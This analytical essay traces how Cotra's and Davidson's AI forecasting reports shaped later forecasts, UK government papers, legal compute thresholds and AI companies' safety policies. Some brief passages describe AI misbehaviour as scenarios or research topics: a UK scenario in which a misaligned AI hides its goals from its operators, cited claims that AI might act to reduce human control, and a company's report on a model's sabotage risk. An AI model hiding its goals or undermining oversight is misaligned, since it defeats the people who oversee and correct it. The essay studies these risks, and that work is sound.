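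The critic also challenged one of Davidson's headline results. Davidson (2023) argued that if the difficulty of AGI is fixed, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner, because AI good enough to speed up research must come earlier. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. The critic replied that this holds only if whatever slows takeoff changes nothing else. For example, if companies find AI hard to fit into their work, takeoff could be slower, but AI could also be a poorer substitute for human researchers. With suitable settings, Davidson's own calculator gives both a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

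Davidson had suggested to the critic that many people have never thought through such specific futures, and that a model might help by showing them one. The critic thought this made the danger worse, since people without a view of their own were more likely to absorb the model's assumptions without noticing. The critic had written the piece partly because readers of big Open Philanthropy reports tended to anchor on the main results and then express their disagreements in the reports' own terms.

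Davidson also encouraged another reviewer to publish five arguments for later dates. One was that adding researchers to a project brings less extra progress than the model assumes, because they duplicate each other's work. The reviewer's correction moves the forecast about five years later at Davidson's best-guess settings. Kokotajlo tried it with his own settings and got a delay of three years.

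### Davidson's work at Forethought

After leaving Open Philanthropy, Davidson continued this research at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. He focused on one question from the takeoff model, whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in its abilities) by improving software, without more chips.

The takeoff model already contained the basic mechanism. It assumes that each doubling of the total research done on algorithms produces 1.25 doublings of their efficiency. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that better algorithms allow proportionally more AI researchers to run on the same chips. After one doubling of total research, there are 2¹·²⁵, or about 2.4, times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so it takes

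2 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 0.84

times as long as the last. Each doubling arrives sooner than the one before until something else limits progress. If doubling the research produced only 0.8 doublings of efficiency, each step would take about 15% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion.

The most disputed limit is computation for experiments. A million new AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. Economists often describe such cases with a formula like

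speed of research = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p)

where L is research labour and C is computation, both relative to today's level, and p measures how easily one can replace the other. If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, research becomes at most four times as fast when p is −0.5, but up to 32 times as fast when p is −0.2. The forecast is very sensitive to a number that nobody knows well. Other researchers have since used a setup similar to Davidson's to estimate how easily labour can replace computation at frontier AI companies.

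History gives some support to those who expect a low limit. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team describes reviewing past advances and running small tests of its own. It found that researchers had needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm the most important improvements. AI researchers might be able to design experiments that need less computation, but past research gives little reason to count on it.

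### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risks asked superforecasters and other participants to predict several quantities similar to the inputs to Cotra's model, including the price of computation, the cost of the largest training run and the efficiency of algorithms for classifying images. When analysts put the typical answers into the model, its median forecast moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

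The main reason was spending. Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. The tournament's high estimate was $70 million, which the typical forecaster thought had only a 5% chance of being too low. Even in the high estimate, spending then took more than six years to double. Epoch later estimated that GPT-4 had already cost $50 million to train in 2022. A comment under *Takeoff speeds update* cites Epoch's estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which came out in 2025. By that measure, Cotra's figure was 2.5 times too high and the tournament's high estimate was nearly six times too low.

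The forecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, but Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. The forecasters' results suggest that general forecasting skill was a poor substitute for Cotra's knowledge of the industry, at least on spending.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, later combined the two sets of inputs. This version stayed close to Cotra's figures for prices and spending but assumed faster progress in algorithms, with the computing requirement halving every 1.3 to 2.3 years. That rate was still much slower than Epoch's later estimate. The combined version gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, compared with 47% in the original.

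Kokotajlo called the exercise good practice but thought it missed the main disagreement, because nobody had asked the forecasters how much computation transformative AI would need. When he changed only Cotra's distribution for that amount, he got a median of about 2030.

### Kokotajlo's forecasts and AI 2027

Kokotajlo compared Cotra's framework to a climate model in a comment under her draft. He kept her trends but replaced her estimates of how much compute would be required. In Davidson's calculator, his best guess for AGI was 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, less than a millionth of Davidson's. He also estimated that AI able to do 100% of tasks would require 100 times as much compute as AI able to do 20%, while Davidson's estimate was 10,000 times.

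The simplified example shows how much this matters. From the 10²³ FLOP of 2020, the distance to 3 × 10²⁹ is about 6.5 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate that Cotra and Davidson expected, closing it takes

6.5 ÷ 0.556 ≈ 11.7 years

which gives 2032. That happens to be the median Kokotajlo gave during Cotra's question session in 2021. He could have reached his early date while accepting growth rates that later turned out to be too slow.

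In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI taking over AI research. People in government later read it. Its forecast of computing power uses steps like Cotra's, such as working out who will make the chips and who will pay for them. But its forecast of when AI will be able to do the research extrapolates from recent progress, including growth in the length of task that AI can complete, instead of using biological anchors. That forecast also relies on assumptions about how effective compute translates into longer tasks.

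The effective horizon in Cotra's report was a guess about training, whereas METR's time horizon is a measurement of finished systems, so forecasters can check it whenever a new system comes out. They still have to guess how long the horizon must be before AI starts seriously improving itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures team thought it was somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

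The project released a more detailed model in December 2025. It simulates AI speeding up its own development as it gets better at coding and at choosing which experiments to run. This process is closer to Davidson's feedback loop than to anything in the biological anchors report.

The people behind these models had worked together before. Kokotajlo wrote most of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's summary of the takeoff model. In the acknowledgements of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks Kokotajlo for feedback, along with Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* also extrapolates effective compute. Davidson thanks Yudkowsky too, who rejects the whole approach, so the acknowledgements show only that Davidson asked these people for their opinions.

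### The dispute over credit

The 2025 argument over Open Philanthropy's beliefs included the question of how much Kokotajlo's later work owed to Cotra. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* remembered him saying in a 2022 talk that he stood on her shoulders, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw it that way. Another participant quoted an earlier comment in which he called her report the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines. He would ask people whether they had read it. If they had, he explained why he thought the requirement should be much lower, and if they hadn't, he explained why every discussion should start with the report.

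He valued the framework because it could express almost any view. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and then lower it over time at the rate developers are likely to gather data.

Critics saw that flexibility as a weakness. One told Kokotajlo that his models obviously didn't build on Cotra's and that he was dividing the credit strangely. Another participant, apparently Yudkowsky, asked why anyone would trust a method that gives 2030 or 2050 equally easily. He thought it would be more honest to admit that the intuition comes first and the parameters afterwards. A defender compared Cotra's model to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain quantities, and argued that bad estimates of those quantities don't make the equation wrong.

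The defender is right about the formula, but it allows any date, so it doesn't deserve much credit for a particular one. Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about the most important input from the start, so his early date did not come from her. The general idea of waiting for computers to match the brain didn't come from her either, since the roboticist Hans Moravec had used it for a forecast in 1988. Cotra's contribution was to separate spending, prices, algorithms and the computing requirement and give each an explicit number, which let Crox trace most of a large error to one of them. On the four-level scale, her report was an input to Kokotajlo's thinking. His own testimony is good evidence of that because he credited her even though he rejected her conclusion.

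The biological part has fared worst. Kokotajlo and Crox both replaced it with other ways of estimating the requirement, and *AI 2027* did without it. In the same discussion, the commenter who appears to be Shah still defends it as a bad way of predicting timelines, but better than every other way. He listed ways to test its central assumption, that human technology lags behind nature by a similar amount in different fields. Researchers could choose the measurements in advance, compare more pairs of natural and artificial things, and repeat the comparison for 1950 or 2000. He didn't blame Open Philanthropy for not doing this, because few people could do it and he thought Davidson's takeoff model was a better use of their time.

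## Did governments and their advisers use them?

Forecasters could change the inputs to Cotra's or Davidson's model, but civil servants usually had room for only one sentence and a footnote. That sentence had to be acceptable to experts who disagreed about whether human-level AI was coming at all. British officials left a clear record of what they used, because they published heavily referenced papers on advanced AI for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and updated part of that work in 2026.

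These papers show what officials relied on, but they don't state government policy or show what ministers decided. They also can't have led to the summit, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had already announced it that June.

### What British officials cited in 2023

The main paper is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper with 279 notes. *Frontier AI* cites neither the biological anchors report nor the takeoff model, but it does cite five other works by Open Philanthropy's staff: a blog post by Karnofsky, short articles by Cotra and Davidson, a paper that Davidson was writing with two co-authors, and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. An annex, *Future risks of frontier AI*, cites Davidson's summary of the takeoff model.

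| Work | Claim that officials attached it to | Level of use |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's post, 2021 | Some forecasts give human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035 | Input |
| Cotra's article, 2023 | The pace of progress surprised forecasters and machine-learning experts | Input |
| Davidson's article, 2023 | AI could speed up AI research, and a leading company could extend its lead this way | Input |
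| Davidson and co-authors, then unpublished | Developers can improve a trained model at a small fraction of the training cost | Input |
| Carlsmith's report | An AI system might act to reduce human control without anybody telling it to | Input |
| Davidson's summary of the takeoff model (annex) | People have made numerical forecasts about AI | Mention |

Cotra's forecast reached the discussion paper through Karnofsky. Officials wrote that forecasts based on "historic trends in computing costs and growth in AI research inputs" sometimes give more than a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. The description of computing costs matches Cotra's biological anchors report, and the description of research inputs matches Davidson's report on semi-informative priors. Cotra had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%, and Davidson had put the chance of AGI by the same year at 8%. Only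 Cotra's figure is above 10%, which would explain the word "sometimes".

A minister who read the whole passage would have come away with the same impression without the sentence that drew on Karnofsky's post. Just before that sentence, officials gave the same figure, more than 10% by 2035, from surveys of machine-learning researchers. They listed three surveys with 1,436 respondents in total and warned that only 17% to 20% of the people invited had replied. Just after the sentence, they wrote that many researchers, and perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people generally within 20 years.

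Officials did not take their growth rates from Cotra or Davidson. They used research by Epoch, and wrote that spending on computation for frontier models was tripling each year, that its price was falling by about 30% a year, and that better algorithms were halving the computation needed each year. Together these make effective compute grow by a factor of

3 × (1 ÷ 0.7) × 2 ≈ 8.6

a year. In the simplified example, with its gap of 12 orders of magnitude, that rate closes the gap in about 13 years and puts the crossing in 2033. The growth that Cotra and Davidson expected puts it in 2042. Officials never did this sum, and the UK government's paper has no central date of its own. But by October 2023 they had in their notes most of the correction that Crox later made to Davidson's model.

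Their spending figures differ even more from Cotra's. They assumed a training run's cost would start at a reported $50 million for GPT-4 and triple every year for seven years. That comes to $109 billion, although their note says $150 billion. On Cotra's trend, the largest run of 2030 would cost about $6 billion. Officials used the $100 billion figure to argue that developers would need new approaches to keep up the pace after 2030, not to predict that a run would cost that much. Cotra had a similar reason for capping spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

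Davidson's article had more effect on the discussion paper's reasoning. Officials cited it for the central idea of his takeoff model, that AI could automate AI research and so leave less time to prepare for the risks. They cited it again in a passage on competition, about how an early lead might grow if the leading company used its AI to build the next system. They used none of his numbers in either passage. They also cited a 2019 report by the researcher Eric Drexler for the first claim and, for the second, a news story about Anthropic telling investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

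Officials cited Carlsmith's report for one step in their discussion paper's argument about losing control of AI. They reasoned that an AI system would need both the disposition to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against countermeasures. It might acquire the disposition by accident, since developers can't yet guarantee that a system has the goals they intended, and many unintended goals are easier to achieve with less human interference. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for this last point. They cited Carlsmith and a paper by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and colleagues for the claim that future systems may pursue their goals consistently enough for this to matter. They then cited critics who doubt that anyone can assess such scenarios. Carlsmith's report, which is about the danger from AI rather than when advanced AI will arrive, is the only one of Open Philanthropy's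 long reports that the discussion paper cites directly.

### How the work reached officials

The discussion paper refers to Davidson's unpublished paper, which nobody could have found by searching the literature. Somebody involved in the discussion paper must have seen a draft or heard about it from someone who had.

This could have happened in several ways. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's two technical advisers, was on the panel of eight experts who reviewed the UK government's paper. The panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, so it did not represent a single school of thought. Davidson had presented the takeoff model in March 2023 at a seminar of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The economist Anton Korinek, a GovAI researcher, advised on the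 annex, as did more than 50 other experts, including Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton.

The shared-funder problem applies to governments too, though less strongly. Officials had no financial tie to Open Philanthropy and no reason to flatter it, so their citations are better evidence of persuasion than a grantee's would be. But some of their advisers did have financial ties to it. If an official asks five experts what to read and three recommend the same article, the official may not know that those three share a funder.

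Open Philanthropy probably had more influence here through its funding of Epoch than through its own forecasts. The discussion paper's notes cite at least seven works by Epoch or its staff, on training costs, the growth of computation, progress in algorithms and the supply of data. The paper uses Epoch's figures throughout its account of recent progress, while the five works by Open Philanthropy's own staff support a handful of sentences. Elsewhere in Europe, the think tank CFG, which writes scenarios for advanced AI, similarly lists Epoch as a source on how AI will scale, alongside Stanford University's AI Index for the effects on society.

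### Why the annex gave no date

In the annex, UK government officials cited Davidson's takeoff model but explained why they would not rely on work of its kind. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it has to make assumptions about the future, often draws on a narrow pool of expertise, and has both overestimated and underestimated technological progress. They gave examples of what an AI forecast might leave out: the effect of combining several AI systems, the role of organisations and the law, and the public's willingness to use the technology.

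The last two objections apply only partly to Davidson. His dates are for when AI could do the work, and he expected actual use to come later. Regulation and public resistance could lengthen that gap without making his dates for capability wrong. But they could also slow AI research, for example if a government limited the size of training runs, and that would delay his dates for capability too.

The officials cite the takeoff model in the same sentence as a paper, submitted to Open Philanthropy's worldviews contest, arguing that transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely. Because the two forecasts differ so much, citing them together supports the officials' caution but doesn't show which forecast, if either, they believed.

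Officials asked experts for dates instead. The answers ranged from 2025 to 2070, and included "never". Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, but officials noted that many who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it. Officials also reviewed surveys from 2011 to 2022, in which estimates of the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not to exist ranged from 2040 to 2068. Cotra's median of 2052 is near the middle of that range, so an official could have arrived at a date around 2050 without using her report.

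The annex argues that the danger of a system depends on what it can do and how people use it, so a model could be very risky while still worse than people at many tasks. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the year in which AI matches people at everything, and on this view that year is not the most useful thing for a government to know.

### Scenarios in place of probabilities

British officials chose to write scenarios, which are stories about different futures that departments can use to test their plans. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, wrote the first set in 2023. Its staff picked five uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They threw out those that made no sense, which left 13, and asked experts to vote for the most varied and informative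 set of five.

The office published these scenarios in April 2025 as the UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The report describes an intelligence explosion as a "wildcard", a possible but unlikely event by 2030 that officials might use as a shock to test their plans. Its references on self-improving AI include an entry from LessWrong, the forum where Cotra had posted her draft. This is evidence that officials were reading work from the same community, but not that they had read her draft.

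By June 2026, the Government Office for Science had a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and set off rapid self-improvement. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) groups five new scenarios under three paths for AI's abilities. On the slowest path, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. On the middle path, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks. On the fastest, called "Take-Off", it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, after the rapid self-improvement has begun.

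This is close to Davidson's subject, and he too measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks AI could do. The middle and fastest paths differ on the question that he and his critics argue about. On the middle path, AI automates much of AI research but gets diminishing returns because computation and good data run short. On the fastest, each generation of AI helps build the next one more quickly.

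Even so, the Government Office for Science cited no Open Philanthropy report. It credited the feedback loop to a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's researchers may have learned about the loop from Davidson, but they had many other possible sources. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, Bostrom wrote about "takeoff" in 2014, and by 2026 AI companies were openly trying to automate their own research. The scenario's name is therefore weak evidence of Davidson's influence.

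Epoch, by contrast, accounts for 15 items in the reference list. The office also used METR's measurements, in which the length of software task that AI can complete half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If Astral Codex Ten is right that Cotra introduced the idea of time horizons, these measurements reflect some of her thinking, though the references don't show it.

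The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, arguing that collecting more data or calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Cotra based her project on the opposite assumption, that a careful person can put useful numbers on such a question even when the evidence is poor.

Each approach has a drawback. Suppose a £1 billion programme would prevent £20 billion of damage if Take-Off happened and do nothing otherwise. It is worth paying for if the chance of Take-Off is above 5%. The Treasury can't tell whether it is from five scenarios without probabilities, and an official may end up treating them as equally likely, which gives Take-Off a 20% chance that nobody has defended. A model would supply a probability, but it could be badly wrong, as Cotra's rate for algorithms was. A plan that works tolerably in all five scenarios does not depend on getting that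 rate right.

The Department of Health and Social Care used the three scenarios in which AI is most capable, including Take-Off, to look for weak points in its strategies. Its staff interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the scenarios were credible. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed AI would be highly capable because it was asking how the health system would use and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist.

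That assumption can't have come from the biological anchors report, which gave transformative AI only an 8% chance by 2030. A stress test is supposed to use demanding cases, so the department wasn't necessarily predicting anything. Its staff could plan for very capable AI without first settling when it would arrive, the question Cotra had spent more than two years trying to answer. The department used the scenarios in its analysis, but the case study does not describe a policy that changed as a result.

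### The thresholds in law

Two legal thresholds look at first like a more lasting effect of the reports. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and its developer then has extra duties. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

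Both rules treat training computation as a rough guide to what a model can do. That idea predates Cotra's report, which also depends on it. The UK government described the standard way of analysing AI progress in terms of computing power, data and algorithms, citing a 2018 study of training computation by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI. It also cited a 2020 paper on the same three factors by Ben Buchanan, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It cited the scaling laws published by OpenAI researchers in January 2020, and later work by DeepMind, for the finding that performance improves predictably with more computation.

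All of this research except the DeepMind work came out before Cotra's draft. Amodei later advised her, so on this point earlier research influenced her report. Hernandez also co-wrote the study of image classifiers that Cotra used as her main evidence on algorithms. Regulators who wanted a measure of capability in 2023 could have used the same research directly.

The size of the thresholds is further evidence against a link. Cotra's median requirement for transformative AI was about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Even if algorithms became three times as efficient in each of the next three years, the requirement in 2023 would have been

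3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 10³³ FLOP

which is ten million times the American threshold and a hundred million times the European one. Her lowest anchor, a single human lifetime, had a median of 10²⁸. A regulator who believed these figures and wanted to catch transformative AI would have drawn the line much higher.

The lawmakers seem to have based their thresholds on existing models. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which put it just above the European threshold and below the American one. The European rule therefore covered the best models of the day, and the American rule covered the next generation. Neither threshold depends on a forecast of when AI will transform the economy.

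### Grants to think tanks and fellows

Open Philanthropy could reach governments more directly by funding people who advised them. It provided $55 million to start CSET in 2019, before any of the forecast reports came out. Buchanan wrote his paper on computing power, data and algorithms there and later became the Biden White House's special adviser on AI. In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, had helped shape the reporting requirements in Biden's executive order. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year.

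Politico had reported earlier, in October 2023, that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network was drawing Washington's attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some also worried that the rules it favoured, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

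A funder can affect which risks an office thinks about by choosing which kinds of expert to pay for, even if it never suggests a conclusion, so the criticism does not depend on any fellow having read Cotra. Offices could turn fellows down or ignore their advice. Many had nobody else who understood the technology, so some probably made better decisions with a fellow than without one, but having no other expert also made it harder for an office to notice if the advice was one-sided.

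Any influence that Open Philanthropy had in Washington could have come from these grants rather than from the reports. If an official came to care about the most capable models in 2023, the cause could have been Cotra's argument, a colleague whose salary Open Philanthropy paid, or the release of ChatGPT. Both the money for CSET and Cotra's research also followed from Karnofsky's decision in 2016 to make AI a priority. Her report could have strengthened the case for later grants, such as those to Horizon and RAND, but it can't have been the reason for the earlier grant to CSET.

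### Officials who read *AI 2027*

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a story Kokotajlo's group published after Open Philanthropy's reports. This is the best-known case of a senior politician reading an AI forecast. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to slow AI down, Vance wondered what would happen if America paused and China did not.

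Vance said he had read the forecast, which is better evidence of readership than most citations provide. There is no sign that it changed a decision. The story dramatises his worry about China, but American politicians of both parties had held that worry for years.

*AI 2027* may have influenced the British scenarios as well. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off scenario, a misaligned AI system hides its goals from the people who run it, a leaked memo hints at the truth, and officials dismiss the danger because they are racing China. *AI 2027* has all of these elements, but the office does not list it in its references. The office's writers may have read it and not thought a work of fiction worth citing, or both groups may have drawn on the same ideas about how AI could go wrong. If the office did borrow from it, citation counts understate how much forecasts have contributed to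 government thinking.

Cotra would deserve little of the credit for either case. Kokotajlo credits her framework, but a vice president or a scenario writer would remember the race, the deception and the early date. She didn't forecast the race or the deception, and her median date was more than 20 years later. Davidson would deserve somewhat more credit, because the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research and he had worked out in detail how fast that might go.

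## Did AI companies use them?

Google DeepMind's researchers cite both the biological anchors report and the takeoff model in their plan for making AGI safe. Anthropic has mainly cited its founders' own research to explain why it expects rapid progress, and OpenAI has given little explanation. The reports' influence on companies' safety policies is harder to judge. Several companies have set a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a process that resembles the feedback loop at the centre of Davidson's model.

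### Google DeepMind's safety plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. One is that AI matching the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks could plausibly arrive by 2030. To support this, the paper reviews about half a century of forecasts. It calls Cotra's work "particularly detailed" and gives her original dates, the earlier dates she revised them to in 2022, and the dates from two of Davidson's reports.

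Those dates are part of a long list that also includes a 1970 forecast by I. J. Good, who expected human-level machines in about 1993, and three surveys of AI researchers, in which the median date moved from 2061 to 2047. The authors chose the forecasting site Metaculus as the best example of support for short timelines. Its users gave an 80% chance that AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2029.

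The paper concludes that nobody knows the date and that the company needs safety measures it could apply quickly to its existing training methods. The plan leaves out slower, more fundamental research. Open Philanthropy's reports were used as inputs but were easily replaceable. Without them, the listed dates would still run from the 2020s to the middle of the century, and the conclusion would be the same.

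Shah and colleagues used Cotra's report more specifically in deciding which dangers to leave for later. One was goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change and its safety training stops working. They chose not to address this directly, partly because Cotra had argued that AI would lag far behind people for a long time in learning how to learn. They also cited a benchmark that tests this skill and a limit on how much step-by-step reasoning current designs can do.

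This is the third level of use, a reason given for a decision. It draws on the argument that led Cotra to take very long training horizons seriously, which made her forecast date later. The clearest effect of her report on the plan was therefore to help justify postponing work on a risk, though the other two reasons might have been enough without it.

The authors also cite Davidson's three-year estimate for takeoff, but they test the idea behind it against other evidence. They describe progress in software with a standard growth equation:

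(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is software efficiency, I is research effort and θ sets the overall pace. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much progress extra effort adds. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort grows in proportion to A, and progress keeps accelerating only if r = λ/β exceeds 1.

Davidson's takeoff model in effect sets r at 1.25. For computer chess, where the data are best, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it at 0.83. At that value, each doubling of the total research takes slightly longer than the last, and progress slows down. But the standard error is 0.15, so the chess estimate doesn't rule out a value above 1. Estimates for other fields were mostly above 1 but too imprecise to establish whether the true values are.

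Shah and colleagues concluded that runaway progress was plausible and that safety research would need AI's help to keep up. They took the question from Davidson and others but did not rely on Davidson's answer. The check was not fully independent of Open Philanthropy, which funded Erdil's employer, Epoch.

Google DeepMind doesn't depend on a grantmaker's money, so its citations are better evidence than a grantee's that the reports persuaded people. But they may partly reflect one person's views, since the lead author, Rohin Shah, appears to be the commenter who defended biological anchors in the 2025 dispute.

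### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own reasons

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might have as much impact as the industrial and scientific revolutions, "perhaps in the coming decade". It traced this belief to the mid-2010s, when some of its staff noticed that larger AI systems were consistently smarter and that the computation used for the largest ones was growing tenfold a year. In 2019, several of the company's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more size and data. They then led the work on GPT-3.

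Many of them had since thought that very rapid progress was likely. At first they worried about possible "walls", such as logical reasoning and long-term memory, but they became more confident as AI systems overcame some of these. The main text doesn't credit any outside forecast.

Company leaders already thought advanced AI might come soon before Cotra published her forecast. AI companies have an obvious interest in saying that their founders foresaw this, but older evidence supports it. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was predicting human-level AI for the late 2020s on his blog by 2011. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had already relied on Dario Amodei and Olah. In 2018, Amodei and Danny Hernandez estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold in six years.

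Scaling laws predict how well a model of a given size will perform on its training task, but not how large it must be to transform the economy. Cotra's anchors were an attempt to estimate that size, so a forecast could still have added something to scaling laws. Anthropic argued without such an estimate that there was plenty of room to grow, because training still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Cotra had used a similar comparison with megaprojects to cap spending in her model. Amodei had advised her, so either could have got the idea from the other, or each could have thought of it separately.

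Anthropic also wrote, two months after Davidson released the takeoff model, that using AI in AI research could make the transition "especially swift". But the company's examples came from its own field. Coding models were making researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic had developed, reduced the company's need for human feedback.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the same loop at about the same time. In it, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, but he gave no source for this. He also wrote that most expert predictions had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience of real systems.

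One passage in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* that readers discussed on LessWrong is closer to Davidson's subject. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, and that an early AGI made a slow takeoff more likely. OpenAI's argument was that if AGI came later, more spare chips would be available (a "compute overhang"), so it could improve more suddenly. Davidson had also linked early AGI with a slow takeoff, but for a different reason. In his model, a slow takeoff means that useful AI appears early and speeds up the research leading to AGI.

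The difference makes direct borrowing unlikely. Some commenters suspected that OpenAI had invented the argument to justify what it already wanted to do, and one pointed out that Altman was later raising money to make more chips, which would add to the overhang. Another commenter used Cotra's framework to interpret the passage. Some of OpenAI's readers evidently knew her concepts, but this doesn't show whether Altman did.

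### How a threshold for automated research works

A frontier safety policy names dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do if a model acquires them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Six cover automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta's policy covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

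Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), one trigger for a full assessment of a model is at least a fourfold gain in effective compute. Testers first check whether the model can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it can, the company tests it further; otherwise, it rules out the higher thresholds.

If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company would have to protect it strongly against theft and argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. The company would need security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

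OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* has two capability levels. A model that reaches the upper level, "Critical", needs safeguards even during development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the definition of "Critical" for self-improvement. The table shows that definition beside the newer threshold from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

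| Company | What AI could do | How much faster progress would be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical level | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Twice the normal pace, plausibly because of automation and likely to speed up further |

In both policies, either condition is enough. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the pace means. If computation grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean two years of such growth in one year, which multiplies effective compute by 9 × 9 = 81.

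The example fits easily into Davidson's model, in which takeoff spans four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Ninefold annual growth covers that distance in

4 ÷ log₁₀ 9 ≈ 4.2 years

and 81-fold growth covers it in 2.1. His median of about three years lies between them. By his estimates, AI that did 40% of AI research would make progress 1.8 times as fast, so a company could reach Anthropic's second condition when AI was doing less than half of the work. The first condition, replacing the whole research staff, would come much later.

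These thresholds are difficult to apply. The critic of OpenAI's policy objected that the policy doesn't define a "generational" improvement, and proposed that the company stop when METR's time horizon reaches two months. More experiments inside a company also don't necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. Fortune (2026) reported that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest recorded level that August, but people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours. Anthropic also distinguishes researchers' productivity from the pace of AI progress.

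Thresholds have already affected what Anthropic does. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. That decision depended on what the model could do, not on a forecast date.

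### Where the thresholds came from

The documented source of these rules is METR, which says it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Anthropic credits METR's framework for the design of its own policy. It says it chose which abilities to cover with help from reports it had commissioned, expert forecasters, public research and discussions with other companies. The public research could include Davidson's takeoff model, but Anthropic doesn't name any of it in that account. If Davidson's work shaped these rules, it has had a practical effect on a leading AI company.

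Resemblance alone is weak evidence that a company used the reports, because the idea that AI could improve AI is much older than Davidson's report. Shah and colleagues quote a version that Good wrote in 1959. Measuring progress by effective compute also has an earlier source. Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated the gains from better algorithms in the study of image classifiers that Cotra used, and Brown later co-founded Anthropic.

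*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) cites Davidson on how AI could improve its own algorithms, and separately lists company policies that recognise this danger. It also proposes its own thresholds, which followed a workshop with 20 participants. The paper shows that specialists connected Davidson's mechanism with the risk these policies address, but not that the companies took the idea from him.

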